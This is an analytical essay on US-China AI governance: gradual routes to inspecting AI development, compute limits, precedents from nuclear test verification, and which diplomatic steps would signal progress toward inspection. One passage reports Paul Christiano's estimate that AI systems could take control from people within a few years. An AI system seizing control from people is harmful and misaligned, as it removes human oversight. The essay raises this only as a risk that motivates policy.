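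Some writers hope to reach inspection through a series of smaller commitments. The Korea Times opinion article on a "brake pedal" for AI proposes starting with voluntary pledges between laboratories and independent evaluation of their models, followed by binding rules and an international enforcement body. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty also has a staged plan in an appendix, but its main text would have inspectors at work within months.

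Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the US-China dialogue will take at least one to two years and will not end in a single arms-control treaty. One reason is that neither government has a body with clear authority to judge the risks of advanced AI. American model evaluation is voluntary and several agencies want to lead it, while in China at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake. Before the two countries could exchange inspectors, each would need an office that could negotiate the rules and make its own companies follow them.

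In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the world greatly slows the intelligence explosion. In the scenario, members of a consortium resume building larger systems in January 2030, once they are confident in their safeguards against model theft. A companion article, *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), sets out what the group still considers uncertain.

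Larsen estimates that an AI research effort with a tenth of the computing power would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If inspectors could confine a secret project to a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have had, it would need about six years to make a year's progress. Inspection could then be useful even if it missed some small sites. But Larsen says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects, and a project that stole an advanced model would start with much of the work already done.

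Plan A relies mainly on limiting research rather than chips. Critics including Tom Davidson have compared the resulting stock of chips to "dry tinder", because governments could quickly use the chips for forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. Each side would need early warning that the other was about to leave. Larsen accepts that a version based on limiting chips would be easier to enforce.

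The plans Larsen considers potential rivals would place different demands on inspectors. Under an indefinite halt, inspectors would have to search everywhere for forbidden work. Under an agreement to limit each country's stock of chips, they would mostly count chips. If the United States regulated its own companies first, it could begin without foreign inspectors and use the experience later. A single international project would put scientists from different countries in the same building, but inspectors would still have to check that nobody was running a competing project elsewhere.

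The main objection to a gradual approach is that there may not be enough time for it. Paul Christiano, who headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three lectures in November. Speaking for himself, he said there was a high risk that AI systems would take control from people within three years, and some risk within six to 12 months. He would probably slow development now, so that companies and governments could build the security and institutions needed to stop later. His third lecture covers transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and what a slowdown would involve.

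Christiano sees weak security as a major obstacle to slowing down AI development. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that someone would steal it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) summarises his proposal as a pause in improving the most advanced algorithms until security and methods of controlling AI are ready. The same security work might make inspection easier to accept, because foreign inspectors could steal less from a well-protected laboratory.

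On Christiano's timetable, the two years the Asia Society allows for a dialogue would use up most of the time available. He stresses that his estimate is subjective. Governments that think the danger is decades away will have no reason to hurry. So people disagree about whether to negotiate in stages in large part because they disagree about timing.

### Could engineers start before the diplomats?

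Engineers could begin work on verification before governments agree on what to limit. The main precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which a disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976. Seismologists from rival countries worked out how to combine their records to detect nuclear explosions anywhere. They tested the system internationally in 1984 and 1991, and in 1995 they began a third trial that developed into the monitoring network for the test-ban treaty. Formal negotiations on the treaty started only in 1994, after the scientists had been working together for 18 years.

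The group left governments to decide how much certainty a test ban would need, so a country could send its seismologists without promising to stop nuclear testing. Daley takes the group's work as evidence that technical testing can come before political agreement, but thinks two decades is too long to wait for AI. He suggests short rounds of tests that engineers can keep revising, starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

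The United States and the Soviet Union set a faster precedent in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately. By June 1990 the governments had agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force that December. Soviet scientists worked at the Nevada test site in 1988 without a Senate vote on the experiment.

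The rules came about 21 months after the experiment. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's capabilities in software development double every seven months, so they would increase eightfold in that time. Methods of counting chips would probably still work after such an increase, but methods of telling one kind of computation from another might need replacing before diplomats had finished writing them into an agreement.

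American and Chinese engineers could hold a first round of tests without visiting each other. Each team could put the same type of power meter in one of its own data centres, run an agreed list of jobs and exchange the results. In a second round, each team could watch the other's test in a small facility that holds no commercial models. American export controls might complicate even these tests, because the United States restricts the sale to China of the chips most worth testing.

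Unofficial meetings would be a good place to plan such tests. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have long held a dialogue on AI and national security, where participants can explore ideas before their governments settle on positions. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and joint tests would have to depend on mutual interest too.

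### A first stage or a substitute?

Some supporters of the US-China talks want them to go no further than consultation. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* backs crisis channels but warns participants not to let the talks drift towards enforceable limits. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began as talks. Neither agreement provided for inspectors, so neither shows that talks can lead to inspections. The Stockholm Document is a better example, because governments added inspections after a decade of giving notice of military exercises, once Moscow had dropped its opposition.

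China warned the United States before long-range missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, but it has rebuffed calls to commit to new notification agreements, according to ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility*. Beijing might like the AI channel because it could likewise choose when to use it.

Observers should judge whether the channel is leading towards inspection by looking for steps that the governments would be unlikely to take if it were not. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the channel will lead to inspection. If the governments would open a working telephone line with 90% probability when the channel will lead to inspection and 80% when it won't, the opening of the line should raise the observer's estimate only to 22%. If the corresponding probabilities for a joint test of monitoring equipment are 40% and 5%, a test should raise the estimate from 20%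 to 67%.

| Step | What it would suggest about inspection |
|---|---|
| An office that answers at any hour | Very little, because any emergency channel needs one |
| A written definition of an incident, with a deadline for reporting | A little, because each side could then complain of a late report |
| A duty to answer the other side's questions by a deadline | More, because each government would have accepted that it must explain itself |
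| Handing over an AI agent's records after an incident | A good deal, because the receiver could begin to check the explanation |
| Joint tests of monitoring equipment | A good deal, because an incident channel does not need them |
| A visit to a working data centre, even by invitation | Most of all, because a government would have shown that it can manage the risk to its secrets |

VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that when Bessent described his plans on 10 November, he did not say whether the channel was working. Before the September summit, American officials had also wanted a joint working group of people with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, according to the Hindustan Times. Such a group would at least give the governments people who could discuss inspection. The governments would probably be using the channel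 as a substitute for inspection if they left AI within the trade talks, closed the channel during a dispute over chips, or cited it as a reason to refuse anything more.
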